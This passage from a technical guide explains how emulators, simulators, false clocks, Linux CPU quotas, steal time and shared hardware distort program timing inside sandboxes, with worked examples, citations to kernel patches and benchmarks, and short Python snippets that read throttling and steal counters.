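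The mode makes runs repeatable, because a timer goes off after the same instruction every time:

1. QEMU calculates how many instructions the guest can execute before its next timer is due.
2. It translates the guest's code in blocks, and subtracts the length of each block from this budget before executing it.
3. If a block is too long for the remaining budget, QEMU translates a shorter one that ends exactly when the timer is due.
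4. If an instruction in the middle of a block accesses a device, QEMU returns the unexecuted instructions to the budget, so the device gets the exact time.

Suppose the loop runs on a 3 GHz processor that completes two instructions per cycle. In 3 milliseconds it executes 18 million instructions, so at 32 nanoseconds per instruction the emulated clock measures 576 milliseconds. Another program also takes 3 milliseconds, but it spends most of that time waiting for memory and completes only one instruction every ten cycles. It executes 900,000 instructions, and the emulated clock measures 28.8 milliseconds. The two programs are equally fast on real hardware, but the emulated clock makes the second look 20 times as fast as the first.

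QEMU does not try to emulate how long an instruction takes on real hardware, and its manual already contained a warning when the developers added the option that instruction counts often have little relation to actual performance. The ratios and ordering of measured times are therefore unreliable too. Measuring how time grows with input size is safer, because the number of instructions in an n log n sort still grows roughly as n log n.

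Repeating the loop doesn't help, because the execution time is deterministic from the guest's point of view, according to Zephyr Project's *CONFIG_QEMU_ICOUNT*. The average of a thousand runs is still 576 milliseconds. The lack of variation is a clue that the clock is simulated, because on real hardware a hundred runs of a 3-millisecond loop almost never agree to the nanosecond.

The operator can instead let QEMU adjust the rate to keep virtual time within a few seconds of real time. An hour-long measurement then roughly matches the real elapsed time, but this is how long the emulator takes, and a real processor would be much faster. An error of up to a few seconds is far too large for timing a 3-millisecond loop.

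Sleeps can also be misleading. The manual text in the QEMU bug report *-icount sleep=on|off documentation is confusing* describes a setting that makes virtual time jump to the next timer deadline whenever the processor sleeps. A one-second sleep then ends almost immediately in real time, while the guest's clock advances a full second.

According to the KVM Forum talk *From time to time* (2025), icount runs all virtual processors on a single thread and adds their instruction counts together. If four virtual processors each execute a quarter of the loop's 18 million instructions, the clock still measures about 576 milliseconds, so a model asked how much faster the program runs with four threads would find no speedup. The talk proposes giving each virtual processor its own clock and letting the most active one set the system's time.

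### Simulated processors and the PIE benchmark

More detailed simulators also model the features of a processor that determine its speed, such as caches and the order in which it executes instructions. They count simulated cycles and calculate the duration from the count. gem5 is a widely used simulator of this kind. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) used it for PIE, a dataset of more than 77,000 pairs of C++ programs. Each pair consists of a program and a faster version of it.

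"Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits", the paper that introduced the PIE dataset, turned to simulation after timing 500 pairs of identical programs with Hyperfine, a benchmarking tool. Dividing one time by the other should give a speedup of 1, but the mean was 1.12 with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91. In CodeNet, the collection of competition programs from which PIE comes, the recorded CPU times of two identical submissions differed by a factor of 2.44.

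Noise alone can push the mean speedup above 1. If one of two identical runs takes twice as long as the other, the ratio is either 2 or 0.5, and these average 1.25. This matters for PIE because Shypula and colleagues count a program as optimized if it is at least 10% faster, a threshold below the average false speedup in their test.

Choosing the best of several attempts makes the problem worse, and some of the paper's results use the fastest of eight programs that a model generates. If the false speedups were independent and normally distributed, the best of eight unchanged programs would appear about 1.6 times as fast as the original. The strongest prompting method without PIE's data achieved about the same speedup, 1.60, in the simulator. The best fine-tuned model's speedup of 6.86 is too large for such noise to explain.

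gem5 gives the same duration each time it runs a deterministic program, so identical programs get a speedup of exactly 1. Shypula and colleagues configured it as an Intel Skylake processor and ran more than 42.8 million simulations to obtain new times for the dataset. The cost is speed. At 200,000 simulated instructions a second, a plausible rate for detailed simulation, the 3-millisecond loop takes 90 seconds. The experiments stopped simulations after two minutes, and the paper notes that this limit may introduce slight variability.

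A simulated duration is a prediction of how long the program would take on the configured processor. It can differ from the time on a real Skylake chip because the simulator simplifies the hardware and a real machine also runs other work. If gem5 predicts 3.4 milliseconds for the loop, every repetition under the same conditions gives 3.4, which is 13% too high. Detecting the error requires a measurement on the real chip. A grader can mark the simulated value right or wrong if the question asks for the time in that simulator.

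*SWE-fficiency* (2025), a later benchmark in which models speed up real software projects, still measures actual running times and divides the model's speedup by an expert's. In one example, the expert made a task 20.5 times as fast and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made it 2.3 times as fast, for a score of 0.113. Over three runs of the benchmark, the overall score varied by less than 0.5%. This stability comes partly from combining many tasks, so individual durations may have varied more.

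### False dates

Some tools give one program a false date without changing the system's clock. libfaketime, for example, replaces the C library's time functions by loading a library into the process. An evaluator might use it to keep an old test working after a security certificate has expired.

If the false clock differs from the real one by a constant amount, the loop still measures 3 milliseconds. The operator can also freeze the clock, so that the loop measures 0, or run it at double speed, so that the loop measures 6 milliseconds every time. By default, libfaketime alters the monotonic clock too, so comparing it with the wall clock won't expose the change. A program that bypasses the C library, as programs written in Go usually do, still gets the real time. The question "what is today's date?" then has two defensible answers, and the grader has to decide in advance which one counts.

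A runtime can also show a false date by mistake. From 30 July 2026, Cloudflare Workers unintentionally exposed Temporal, a newer set of JavaScript date functions. According to Cloudflare's status notice *Incident #6138* (2026), these functions gave the date as 1 January 1970 while `Date.now()` remained correct. Programs that install their own version of Temporal only if the runtime lacks one began calculating with the wrong date. Cloudflare resolved the incident on 4 August. A model could recognize 1970 as impossible, but it could not tell from the date alone that a clock was wrong by a few months.

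## CPU quotas and throttling

A program in a plain container reads the host's clocks, which are usually accurate. The operator often limits how much CPU time the container may use, and Linux enforces that limit by pausing the container's processes, often for tens of milliseconds at a time. The clocks keep running during each pause, so an accurate elapsed time can still be a poor measure of how fast the code runs.

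### How the kernel hands out the budget

A CPU quota limits how much CPU time a control group may use in each fixed period. The period is 100 milliseconds by default and at most one second, according to *CFS Bandwidth Control* in the Linux kernel documentation. On current systems, the file `cpu.max` holds the quota and the period in microseconds. The values `50000 100000` allow 50 milliseconds in every 100, or half a processor, and `200000 100000` allow the equivalent of two processors. If there is no limit, the first value is `max`.

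The group's threads may run on many processors at once, and updating one shared total would be slow, so the kernel hands out the budget in slices.

1. At the start of each period, the kernel refills the group's common pool to the full quota.
2. When one of the group's threads is ready to run on a processor, that processor takes a slice from the pool, by default 5 milliseconds.
3. The kernel subtracts the thread's running time from the slice. When the slice is used up, the processor takes another.
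4. If the pool is empty, the kernel throttles the group's threads on that processor, which means that they stop until the next period.
5. If all the group's threads on a processor go to sleep early, the processor returns what is left of its slice, except for up to 1 millisecond.

The millisecond of unused quota left on each processor does not expire at the end of the period. A group with threads on 64 processors can therefore exceed its quota by up to 64 milliseconds in one period, although it stays within the quota on average.

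The kernel can also detect late that a group has used up its slice. *Demystifying Serverless Costs on Public Platforms* (2025), a study of cloud services that run short functions, explains that the check often happens only at the next scheduler tick, and ticks are 1 to 10 milliseconds apart. The kernel then deducts the excess from the group's later refills. In the study's example, a group has a quota of 1.45 milliseconds in every 20, and the tick comes every 4 milliseconds. A busy thread runs for 4 milliseconds, waits 36, runs for another 4 and waits 56. With a quota of 50 milliseconds, the same delay shifts each stop by only a few milliseconds.

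Apart from those leftovers, unused budget normally lapses at the end of the period, which hurts programs with an uneven load. In *CPU-Limits kill Performance*, Shetty, Shwartz and colleagues (2025) put a CPU limit on one of the 19 containers in a hotel-booking test application. The limit was at least as high as the container's existing CPU use, yet the response time of the slowest requests rose fivefold.

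The burst option lets a group save unused CPU time for later periods. The operator limits how much it can save with `cpu.max.burst`, which is zero by default and can't exceed the quota. If both are 50 milliseconds, a group that has been idle can use 100 milliseconds of CPU time in one period before the kernel stops it.

### Quotas, weights and pinning

Linux has two other ways to divide processors among containers, and they affect timing differently.

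| Mechanism | Effect | Kernel setting | Docker option | Kubernetes setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | Stops the group when it has used its budget, even if processors are idle | `cpu.max` | `--cpus`, or `--cpu-quota` with `--cpu-period` | CPU limit |
| Weight, or shares | Divides processor time in proportion when groups compete for it | `cpu.weight` | `--cpu-shares` | CPU request |
| Pinning | Restricts the group to certain processors | `cpuset.cpus` | `--cpuset-cpus` | Static policy of the CPU Manager |

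A Docker container has none of these limits unless the operator sets one. Docker's *Resource constraints* gives `--cpus="1.5"` as the equivalent of a 150-millisecond quota in a 100-millisecond period. Kubernetes runs containers across a cluster of machines, and its page *Assign CPU Resources to Containers and Pods* describes a container with a request of 0.5 CPU, a limit of 1 CPU and a program that tries to use 2. If that program runs two busy threads under the default 100-millisecond period, it uses its 100-millisecond quota in the first 50 milliseconds and then stops for the remaining 50.

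Weights matter only when processors are scarce. Shetty and colleagues describe two processes with 400 and 600 shares competing for one processor. The processes are entitled to 40 and 60 milliseconds of every 100, but if the first uses only 20, the second can use the remaining 80. If the second also has a quota of 60 milliseconds, it stops at 60 and the processor is idle for the other 20.

Pinning doesn't cause regular pauses. Four threads pinned to one processor take turns, so if each needs 100 milliseconds of CPU time, all four finish after 400 milliseconds. Docker's pinning option doesn't reserve the processor, so other containers can still use it. Kubernetes can reserve whole processors for a container, but only if the operator changes the CPU Manager policy from its default, which is `none` according to Datadog.

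Shetty and colleagues argue that services that need fast responses should drop quotas and rely on requests alone. For timing, however, quotas have the advantage that their distortion can be calculated from two numbers in a file. Without a quota, a program's elapsed time depends on how busy its neighbours are, which cannot be looked up from inside the sandbox. Kubernetes also reserves its highest service class for containers whose limit equals their request, so the sandboxes that a cluster protects best are likely to have a quota.

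### How a ratio of 5 becomes 8.75

Suppose a sandbox may use 50 milliseconds of CPU time in every 100-millisecond period, and nothing runs in it except a single-threaded program that only computes. Assume also that the program starts at the beginning of a period with a full budget, and that the kernel stops it exactly when the budget is spent.

A job that needs 40 milliseconds of CPU time fits into the first 50-millisecond budget and finishes in 40 milliseconds. A job that needs 200 milliseconds runs in four 50-millisecond bursts with three 50-millisecond pauses between them, so it takes 350 milliseconds. The second job is five times as much work, but its measured time is 8.75 times as long.

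*Demystifying Serverless Costs on Public Platforms* gives the general formula. If a job needs CPU time T under a quota Q and a period P, its elapsed time is

d = ⌊T/Q⌋ × P + (T mod Q),

where ⌊T/Q⌋ is the number of full budgets the job uses and T mod Q is what remains. If nothing remains, the job ends with its last burst and d = (T/Q − 1) × P + Q.

| CPU time needed | Elapsed time | Elapsed time / CPU time |
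|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 40 ms | 1.00 |
| 60 ms | 110 ms | 1.83 |
| 200 ms | 350 ms | 1.75 |
| 201 ms | 401 ms | 2.00 |
| 2,000 ms | 3,950 ms | 1.98 |

Increasing the work from 200 to 201 milliseconds adds 51 milliseconds of elapsed time. The study found such steps on AWS Lambda, which gives a function processor time in proportion to its memory size. The average duration of an encryption function jumped at certain memory sizes, including about 1,400, 700 and 470 megabytes, instead of changing smoothly. It was also consistently below the expected value, which doubles when the function has half a processor, because short functions finished before their quota took full effect.

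Throttling also distorts measurements of how running time grows with input size. If a linear program needs 40 milliseconds of CPU time for one input and 80 for an input twice as large, the measured times are 40 and 130 milliseconds. The growth exponent is then log₂(130/40), or 1.70, closer to quadratic than to linear.

A script that times several jobs in a row rarely starts each one with a full budget. Suppose it runs the 40-millisecond job and then the 200-millisecond job. The second job starts with 10 milliseconds of budget left and stops four times instead of three, so it takes 400 milliseconds and the ratio is 10. If the interpreter has already used 30 milliseconds to start up, the short job has only 20 left. It runs for 20 milliseconds, waits for 50 and runs for another 20, taking 90 in total. The long job again takes 400, so the ratio is 4.4. The measured ratio for the same two jobs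 has now been 8.75, 10 and 4.4, while the true ratio is 5.

Throttling can even make the faster of two programs appear slower. If a 40-millisecond job is throttled and takes 90 milliseconds, it appears slower than a 45-millisecond job that started with a full CPU budget.

Longer runs make the ratio more accurate. With this quota, the elapsed time of a compute-only job differs from twice its CPU time by at most 100 milliseconds, regardless of its starting point, which is 1% of a ten-second run. Both jobs then take about twice as long as they would without a quota, so the factor cancels in the ratio. For a job shorter than the quota, sleeping for at least one whole period before each run usually also helps, because the job then starts with a full budget and finishes before the kernel stops it.

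With the burst option set to 50 milliseconds and the sandbox idle beforehand, the long job runs for 150 milliseconds without stopping, waits for 50 and runs for 50 more. It takes 250 milliseconds in total, 6.25 times as long as the short job.

### Several threads on one budget

All threads in a group share one quota of CPU time. A sandbox with a quota of two processors can use 200 milliseconds of CPU time in each 100-millisecond period. Four busy threads running on four processors use 4 milliseconds of CPU time per millisecond. If the full quota is available at the start of a period, they use it up in 50 milliseconds, and all four wait for the remaining 50.

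A model might have to report how much faster a program runs with four threads than with one. Under a CPU quota, the speedup depends on the length of the job, even if the work divides perfectly.

| Total CPU time | One thread | Four threads | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 ms | 160 ms | 40 ms | 4.0 |
| 800 ms | 800 ms | 350 ms | 2.3 |
| 16,000 ms | 16,000 ms | 7,950 ms | 2.0 |

One thread can't use more than 100 milliseconds of CPU time in a period, so the kernel never throttles it under this quota. The short job runs at the full speed of four processors, but the quota limits the speed of the long one.

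Many programs start one thread for each processor they find. In Python, `os.cpu_count()` normally returns the number of processors in the machine, regardless of the container's quota. `len(os.sched_getaffinity(0))` accounts for pinning but not the quota. So a program in a sandbox with a two-processor quota may start 64 threads on a 64-processor host.

The pool of 200 milliseconds contains 40 slices of 5 milliseconds. If all 64 threads become ready at once, the first 40 processors can use the whole pool, and the other 24 threads have to wait for the next period. If each thread has 5 milliseconds of work, the job takes about 105 milliseconds, compared with 5 without a quota. Two threads would need 160 milliseconds for the same total work but would never be throttled. Using 64 threads can therefore be faster overall, but the program alternates between running for 5 milliseconds and waiting for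 95, and a short measurement inside it can fall in either phase.

A program may also leave budget unused in one period and run out in another. Staff at an insurance company told Shetty and colleagues that one of their services had 16 CPUs but never used more than 10 because of throttling, and that removing the limit solved the problem. Some popular software now reads the limit and sets its thread count to match, so two versions of a program can start different numbers of threads in the same sandbox. An answer about a parallel program's timing is therefore hard to check unless it includes the thread count.

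### CPU time under a quota

CPU time leaves out the stops because the kernel counts it only while a thread is running. The 200-millisecond job has a CPU time of 200 milliseconds with or without the quota, and `process_time()` gives the correct ratio of 5 to the short job. (gVisor only estimates CPU time, so the result there is less reliable.)

Matteo Martelli, an engineer who replied to Lu in *Defer throttle when task exits to user*, measured CPU time and elapsed time while running a stress program for ten seconds at a time. One busy process with a quota of 20% of a processor used 2.01 seconds of CPU time in 10.02 seconds. Four processes with a quota of 200% used 20.11 seconds of CPU time in 10.00 seconds. Both totals are within 1% of what the quota allows.

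The program also counts the operations it completes, and in the same output the count per second of CPU time ranged from 264 to 1,631 across five tests. Throttling may not have caused this variation, because the operations differ in how much work they require and the tests ran in a virtual machine, where the host may have interrupted the guest. But even when a quota leaves the accounting intact, a program may not do the same amount of work in each second of CPU time. For instance, while the program is stopped, other programs may displace its data from the processor's cache.

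### Reading the throttling counters

The file `cpu.stat` shows whether the kernel stopped a group. Inside a container with current control groups, it is usually at `/sys/fs/cgroup/cpu.stat`, and a program can read it before and after a job:

```python
import time

def cpu_stat(path="/sys/fs/cgroup/cpu.stat"):
    with open(path) as f:
        return {name: int(value) for name, value in map(str.split, f)}

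def measure(job):
    before, start = cpu_stat(), time.perf_counter()
    job()
    elapsed, after = time.perf_counter() - start, cpu_stat()
    return elapsed, {name: after[name] - before[name] for name in after}
```

For the 200-millisecond job under the assumptions above, `nr_throttled`, the number of times the kernel stopped the group, should rise by 3. `throttled_usec`, the total length of the stops in microseconds, should rise by about 150,000, and `usage_usec`, the group's CPU time, by about 200,000. These two times add up to the elapsed time of 350 milliseconds. `nr_periods` counts the periods that have passed, and three stops in four periods mean that the quota strongly affected how long the run took.

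The sum works only for one thread, because the kernel adds up the stopped time on each processor. When it stops four threads on four processors for 50 milliseconds, `throttled_usec` can rise by 200,000 microseconds.

A parent of the sandbox's group may also have a CPU limit. According to *Control Group v2*, in the Linux kernel documentation, the throttling figures in `cpu.stat` count only stops caused by the group's own limit. A container with no limit of its own can therefore show no throttling even when a parent group's limit stops it in every period. On kernels that have it, `cpu.stat.local` includes stops caused by parent groups. If both files lack throttling figures, the kernel's CPU controller, which applies these limits, is off for that group, but a parent group's limit can still stop its processes.

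### Sandboxes that hide the counters

Some sandboxes don't expose these files. In a microVM, the guest's files describe only the guest's own groups, so they don't show a quota that the host places on the whole virtual machine.

A program can still look for gaps in its own running time. *Demystifying Serverless Costs on Public Platforms* did this on three commercial services with a loop that continuously reads the monotonic clock and records every jump of at least 500 microseconds. Reads in an uninterrupted loop are much closer together than that, so a jump means that something stopped the program. In the sandbox limited to 50 milliseconds of CPU time in every 100, the loop should record jumps of about 50 milliseconds, spaced 100 milliseconds apart.

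The study ran the loop for 3,000 seconds in each configuration and compared the pattern of jumps with containers whose settings it controlled. It inferred a period of 20 milliseconds at AWS, 100 at Google and 10 at IBM. These figures are well-supported estimates, because none of the companies publishes its settings, and a provider can change them without notice. A job that needs 30 milliseconds of CPU time on half a processor finishes in 30 milliseconds with Google's period and 50 with AWS's.

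Some jumps have causes other than a quota. At Google, between 6% and 15% of the jumps were shorter than 2 milliseconds, most likely because the scheduler had briefly given the processor to another program. Regular spacing between jumps is a better sign of a quota. The loop can't detect a quota of one processor or more, because a single thread never exhausts it. A program has to run at least three busy threads at once to detect a two-processor quota.

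### Changes to throttling in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, the kernel stopped a group's threads wherever they were, even in the middle of a system call. A stopped thread could be holding a kernel lock, and programs outside the group that needed the lock then also had to wait for the group's next period. In some configurations, the whole machine could hang.

With a change by Schneider (2025) in *sched/fair*, the kernel now marks the group as throttled when its budget runs out but lets each thread finish its system call. The thread stops just before it returns to the program's own code, when it holds no kernel locks. *Scheduler updates for v6.18* (Molnar, 2025) lists the change among those for Linux 6.18. A companion patch by Lu (2025), also in *sched/fair*, starts counting throttled time when the first thread in the group actually stops.

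Lu and Martelli tested whether the change prevented hangs. Lu ran a stress test that hung after about five minutes on the old kernel and ran for several hours without trouble on the new one. Martelli restarted a virtual machine 854 times in 24 hours with the old code and saw 32 stalls, but saw none with the new code. Neither compared the length of ordinary pauses before and after the change, so its effect on the 50-millisecond pauses in the central example has not been measured. The effect should be very small for a program that only computes, because it is almost always running its own code when its budget runs out. A program in a long system call can now overrun its budget by more and may then wait longer. The change doesn't help threads that share a lock within the program, since the kernel can still stop the thread that holds it.

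On a server with 384 processors, 2,000 groups and 20,000 threads ready to run, Lu found that the kernel function that hands out new budget took up to 2 to 4 milliseconds. Some throttled threads may therefore resume a few milliseconds late on a heavily loaded host.

*sched/fair* (Nayak, 2026), a patch series from June 2026, proposed a further change to when the kernel declares a group throttled. With the patches, the kernel does this as soon as its accounting shows that the budget is spent, rather than when it chooses the next thread to run. Nayak tested the change in nested groups with hackbench, a scheduler benchmark. The median time rose 5%, from 207.83 to 218.33 seconds, but the spread between runs also grew sevenfold, and the fastest run with the patches beat every run without them. Nayak attributed the difference to variation between reboots. At least one patch from the series has since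 entered the scheduler maintainers' tree, according to a merge notice also titled *sched/fair*.

A kernel's version number doesn't reliably show which throttling rules apply. The Linux distribution openEuler backports the 2025 change to its 6.6 kernel in *backport task throttle*, and other distributions may do the same.

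## Steal time, shared hardware and processor frequency

In a container, `cpu.stat` shows how often a quota stopped the program. A guest kernel has no such file for limits that the host applies or for competition from other virtual machines for the same processors. KVM instead reports steal time to each guest, which is the time a virtual processor was ready to run but the host did not run it. Steal time does not include slowdowns that happen while the program is running, such as when the processor lowers its frequency.

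### How waiting on the host becomes steal time

KVM runs each virtual processor as an ordinary thread on the host, and the host's scheduler records how long every thread waits for a processor. Costa's original steal-time code used that record, and KVM still did in August 2026, according to kernel code in syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026), a log from an automated kernel-testing service. The recorded wait time reaches the guest in five steps.

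1. When a virtual processor has work to do, its thread joins the queue for a host processor, and the host kernel notes the time.
2. When the thread gets a processor, the host kernel adds the length of the wait to the thread's total, `run_delay`.
3. Before KVM enters the guest again, it adds the growth in `run_delay` since its last update to a field called `steal`. This field is a count of nanoseconds in memory that the host shares with the guest.
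4. At its next timer tick, the guest kernel compares the field with the value it saw last and adds the difference to that virtual processor's steal total.
5. It subtracts the same amount from the length of the tick and counts only the remainder as user, system or idle time.

According to Costa, the host does not count idle time as steal. If a program sleeps for a second on an overloaded host, only the wait between its wake-up and its next turn on a processor counts. Time during which the operator has paused the virtual machine should not count either, because the virtual processor's thread is then asleep, not waiting for a physical processor.

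Red Hat's *steal/stolen time test* (2020), part of the kernel's test suite, checks the shared field by running a virtual processor and a busy thread on the same host processor, which forces the virtual processor to wait. The test fails unless the guest's steal count grows by at least as much as the host's `run_delay`. It supports x86, Arm and RISC-V, but doesn't check how the guest kernel later converts the count into the figures that programs read.

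Those later steps are coarser. Suppose the guest's tick comes every 4 milliseconds and the host withholds the processor for 10 milliseconds. According to a comment in the Linux kernel's accounting code, the guest does not receive the missed ticks later. At the next tick, the kernel finds 10 milliseconds of steal. Because that is longer than a tick, the kernel adds nothing to user time, even if the program ran for 3 milliseconds since the previous tick.

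### Where steal time appears

Red Hat's *Steal Time Accounting* names `/proc/stat` as the place where Linux reports steal, and `top` and `vmstat` as tools that display it, in a column labelled `st`. In `/proc/stat`, it is the eighth number after the word `cpu`. The following code measures elapsed time, CPU time and steal for one job:

```python
import os, time

def steal_seconds():
    with open("/proc/stat") as f:
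        fields = f.readline().split()
    return int(fields[8]) / os.sysconf("SC_CLK_TCK")

def three_times(job):
    steal, cpu, start = steal_seconds(), time.process_time(), time.perf_counter()
    job()
    elapsed = time.perf_counter() - start
    return elapsed, time.process_time() - cpu, steal_seconds() - steal
```

The file gives the number in hundredths of a second, although the shared field is in nanoseconds. The difference between two readings can therefore be wrong by up to 10 milliseconds, or 2.5% of a 0.4-second sort.

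The first line of the file adds up all virtual processors, and the lines below it list them one by one. The Linux kernel adds user time to the process, its control group and the processor's total, but adds steal only to the processor's total. If two programs are busy in the same guest, these totals don't show how much time each one lost to steal.

Whether `process_time()` excludes steal depends on how the guest kernel was built. With `CONFIG_PARAVIRT_TIME_ACCOUNTING`, the scheduler subtracts steal from a program's CPU time. Without it, a single-threaded sort that runs for 0.4 seconds and waits another 0.4 for the host has a CPU time of 0.8 seconds, while `/proc/stat` still shows 0.4 seconds of steal. These add up to 1.2 seconds, though the run lasted only 0.8. If nothing else in the guest was busy, a sum larger than the elapsed time suggests that the option is off.

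Even with the option, a guest with several virtual processors can count stolen time as a program's CPU time. This can happen when one virtual processor updates the scheduling clock of another while the host is still keeping that other one waiting. KVM has not yet refreshed the steal count at that point, so the guest kernel can attribute the wait to the program that was running there. The patch that syzbot examined on 24 August 2026, which was then under review, postpones this accounting until the steal count is up to date.

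### A quota on the whole microVM

An evaluation provider may put a CPU quota on the Firecracker process rather than inside the guest. The virtual processor's thread then stops when the quota runs out. This pause appears as steal time in the guest only if the host counts it as waiting in the run queue.

Costa suspected that a throttled thread would be outside the queue and produce no steal. In a discussion with Costa, Wolf (2012), in *Re*, tested this by putting a virtual processor's thread in a control group with a quota of 50 milliseconds in every 100 and running a busy script in the guest. `top` showed 49.8% steal, almost exactly the share of time the quota takes away, and Costa accepted the result.

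In the same reading, `top` reported 48.3% of the time under hardware interrupts and only 1.9% under user programs, which is not how a busy script should appear. The test is good evidence about steal, but it also shows that the other `top` columns could be misleading in a throttled guest, at least on a kernel from 2012.

Wolf's result follows from how the old scheduler throttled a group. It removed the whole group from the processor's queue but left each thread recorded as waiting. Schneider's change, which Molnar listed for Linux 6.18, removes the threads one at a time, using a scheduler function that leaves the waiting record unchanged. A throttled thread still counts as ready to run, so its wait should begin when it gives up the processor and end when it runs again after the refill. Throttled time should therefore still appear as steal on a current host. This conclusion comes from reading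 the code, and Wolf's measurement was made long before the change.

The job in the quota example needs 200 milliseconds of CPU time but takes 350 milliseconds to finish. Inside a microVM with one virtual processor, it would then raise steal by about 150 milliseconds. The guest's measurement of the job's CPU time would be 200 milliseconds if the guest kernel subtracts steal and about 350 milliseconds otherwise.

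Wolf limited only the virtual processor's thread. A quota on the whole microVM also covers the threads that emulate its disk and network devices. If these use 5 milliseconds of the budget in each period, a busy virtual processor gets 45 milliseconds and shows 55% steal. The quota can also slow input and output without causing any steal. When it stops the thread that emulates the disk, a guest program waiting for data is asleep, so the guest kernel records the time as idle or as waiting for I/O.

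Steal time alone isn't enough to determine whether a quota or a busy host caused it. Wolf proposed reporting the two separately, to show how much of a guest's steal came from a deliberate limit. Costa replied that the host already has the quota's settings, but that the two can't be separated if an operator limits guests simply by running too many of them. Two busy guests on one processor get half each, and when one becomes less active, the other gets more. The kernel's documentation still describes a single `steal` field.

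Steal can also occur on dedicated processors. A bug report for Red Hat's OpenShift Virtualization describes a guest with two virtual processors and dedicated host processors to run them. With a busy process on each virtual processor, `top` consistently showed 10% to 30% steal. At those rates, a sort that needs 0.4 seconds of processor time would take 0.44 to 0.57 seconds.

### The same waiting in a container, in gVisor and in nested machines

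A container on a physical machine has no steal time. The Linux kernel's steal clock returns zero when there is no hypervisor, so the `st` column stays at zero however busy the machine is. If the container runs in a cloud virtual machine, its `/proc/stat` normally shows steal for the whole virtual machine, including time that other containers lost.

A program in a container can find how long it has waited for a processor in `/proc/self/schedstat`, if the kernel keeps these statistics. The file's three numbers are the main thread's CPU time and waiting time, both in nanoseconds, and the number of times it got a processor. The waiting time is the same `run_delay` that KVM uses to calculate steal. It should include time throttled by the CPU quota, which `cpu.stat` also reports separately. If a single-threaded job shows 190 milliseconds of waiting and the quota stopped it for 150, it waited the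 other 40 while other programs used the processor.

gVisor does not offer a reliable equivalent, and its CPU time can include the waiting. A program there can only look for gaps in a tight loop, which show that something stopped the program, but not what.

The operator can read the waiting time on the host in every case, because the threads of a container, the Sentry and a microVM all have a `schedstat` file there. Zakharov, in *qemu*, proposed that libvirt, which manages virtual machines, report this waiting time for each virtual processor, and described it as the steal time inside the guest. A grader with host access can therefore record the wait even if it isn't visible inside the sandbox.

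A microVM inside a rented virtual machine can lose time that neither its own steal count nor its own `schedstat` files include. Its host is the rented machine's kernel, which records only the time threads wait in its own run queue. If the cloud's hypervisor stops the rented machine's virtual processor while the microVM is running on it, that kernel counts the microVM's thread as running rather than waiting. The lost time appears as steal in the rented machine and as CPU time in the microVM. An evaluation provider with this setup should log steal in the rented machine, because a program in the sandbox can't measure it.

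### Slowdowns that no time counter records

A program can run slowly because it shares parts of the hardware with other programs, even when the operating system shows it as the only program on its processor. Its elapsed time and CPU time then rise together, and steal time stays at zero.

Many x86 cores run two hardware threads at once. Linux treats each as a separate processor, but the two share the core's arithmetic units and its fastest caches. When both are busy, together they commonly complete about 20 to 30% more work than one thread would alone. If the gain is 25%, each thread runs at 62.5% of its full speed, so a sort that would take 0.4 seconds with the core to itself takes 0.64 seconds. The kernel counts all 0.64 seconds as CPU time because the program occupied its hardware thread throughout.

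In many clouds, a virtual processor is one hardware thread, and the other thread on the same core, its sibling, may belong to another customer or to the same sandbox. If a sandbox's two virtual processors are siblings, a program with two threads runs 1.25 times as fast as with one, even if the work divides perfectly. The file `/sys/devices/system/cpu/cpu0/topology/thread_siblings_list` shows which processors share a core, but in a guest it shows only the topology that the hypervisor presents.

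An operator can turn off each core's second hardware thread. Linux can also use core scheduling, which lets two programs run on the same core at the same time only if the operator has marked them as mutually trusted. If no trusted program is ready, the kernel leaves the other hardware thread idle and records for how long. Under core scheduling, programs sometimes have to wait, but untrusted neighbours on the same core no longer slow them down. `run_delay` records this waiting time. Two threads of the same sandbox can still slow each other down.

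Cores on the same chip usually share a large cache. A neighbour that reads a lot of data pushes other programs' data out of it, and those programs have to fetch it again from main memory, which might take 90 nanoseconds instead of 15. If the sort makes a million of these slower fetches one after another, it takes 75 milliseconds longer, or 0.475 seconds instead of 0.4. Processors can overlap fetches that do not depend on each other, so the actual delay is often smaller.

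Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data to and from main memory, is also limited. Suppose the limit is 100 gigabytes a second and eleven programs each try to copy data at 20 gigabytes a second. If they share the bandwidth equally, each gets 9.1 gigabytes a second, and its copy takes 2.2 times as long as it would alone. A program whose data fits in its core's own cache would hardly slow down.

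Because of this difference between programs, shared hardware can distort comparisons as well as absolute durations. Suppose program A works on a small amount of data and takes 0.30 seconds, while B reads a large table and takes 0.25. If a neighbour on another core slows B's memory access enough to make B take 50% longer, B needs 0.375 seconds and A still needs 0.30, so A is now faster even though both measurements are accurate.

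Firmware can also interrupt a program. Amsden points out that x86 machines have a system management mode, in which the firmware takes over the processor without involving the operating system. The scheduler's clock keeps running, so the interruption counts as the program's CPU time. Amsden considers the effect much milder than that of virtualization.

### Turbo, power and heat

A processor core's frequency changes while it works. Manufacturers specify a base frequency, which the chip should sustain under a heavy load, and a higher turbo frequency, which it can reach when conditions allow. The chip lowers its frequency for several reasons:

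- More cores are busy, so each gets a smaller share of the chip's power budget.
- The chip has used its allowance of extra power, which may last only some seconds.
- The temperature is close to its limit.
- The program uses wide vector instructions, for which some chips run more slowly.

On a shared machine, most of the factors that set processor frequency depend on what else is running. The same sandbox might run at 3.5 GHz at night, when the server is quiet, and at 2.8 GHz at noon, when it is busier.

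A guest usually cannot see or set the processor frequency. An operating system on a physical machine requests a frequency through special processor registers, but the hypervisor normally withholds these from guests because all the guests on a chip share a power budget. Linux in such a guest has no frequency driver, so the directory `/sys/devices/system/cpu/cpu0/cpufreq` is missing, and the "cpu MHz" line in `/proc/cpuinfo` is typically the fixed rate of the time-stamp counter. Software can calculate a core's average frequency from two other processor counters, APERF and MPERF, but hypervisors commonly hide these too.

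A container on a physical machine can usually read the host's processor frequency from `scaling_cur_freq` in the same directory, but it can't change the frequency unless the operator has given it extra privileges.

A program without access to any of these can estimate the frequency by timing a chain of additions in which each needs the result of the one before. Most current processors complete one such addition per cycle, so if 3.5 billion of them take 1.25 seconds, the core ran at 2.8 GHz. The chain has to be in machine code, because a compiler would simplify it and an interpreter would add many instructions to each step. A full cache doesn't affect the chain because it needs no data from memory, and a busy sibling has little effect because the chain uses only a small part of the core. The chain takes longer if the host interrupts it, so the program should discard runs with steal or gaps.

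### Why ticks of the time-stamp counter are not cycles

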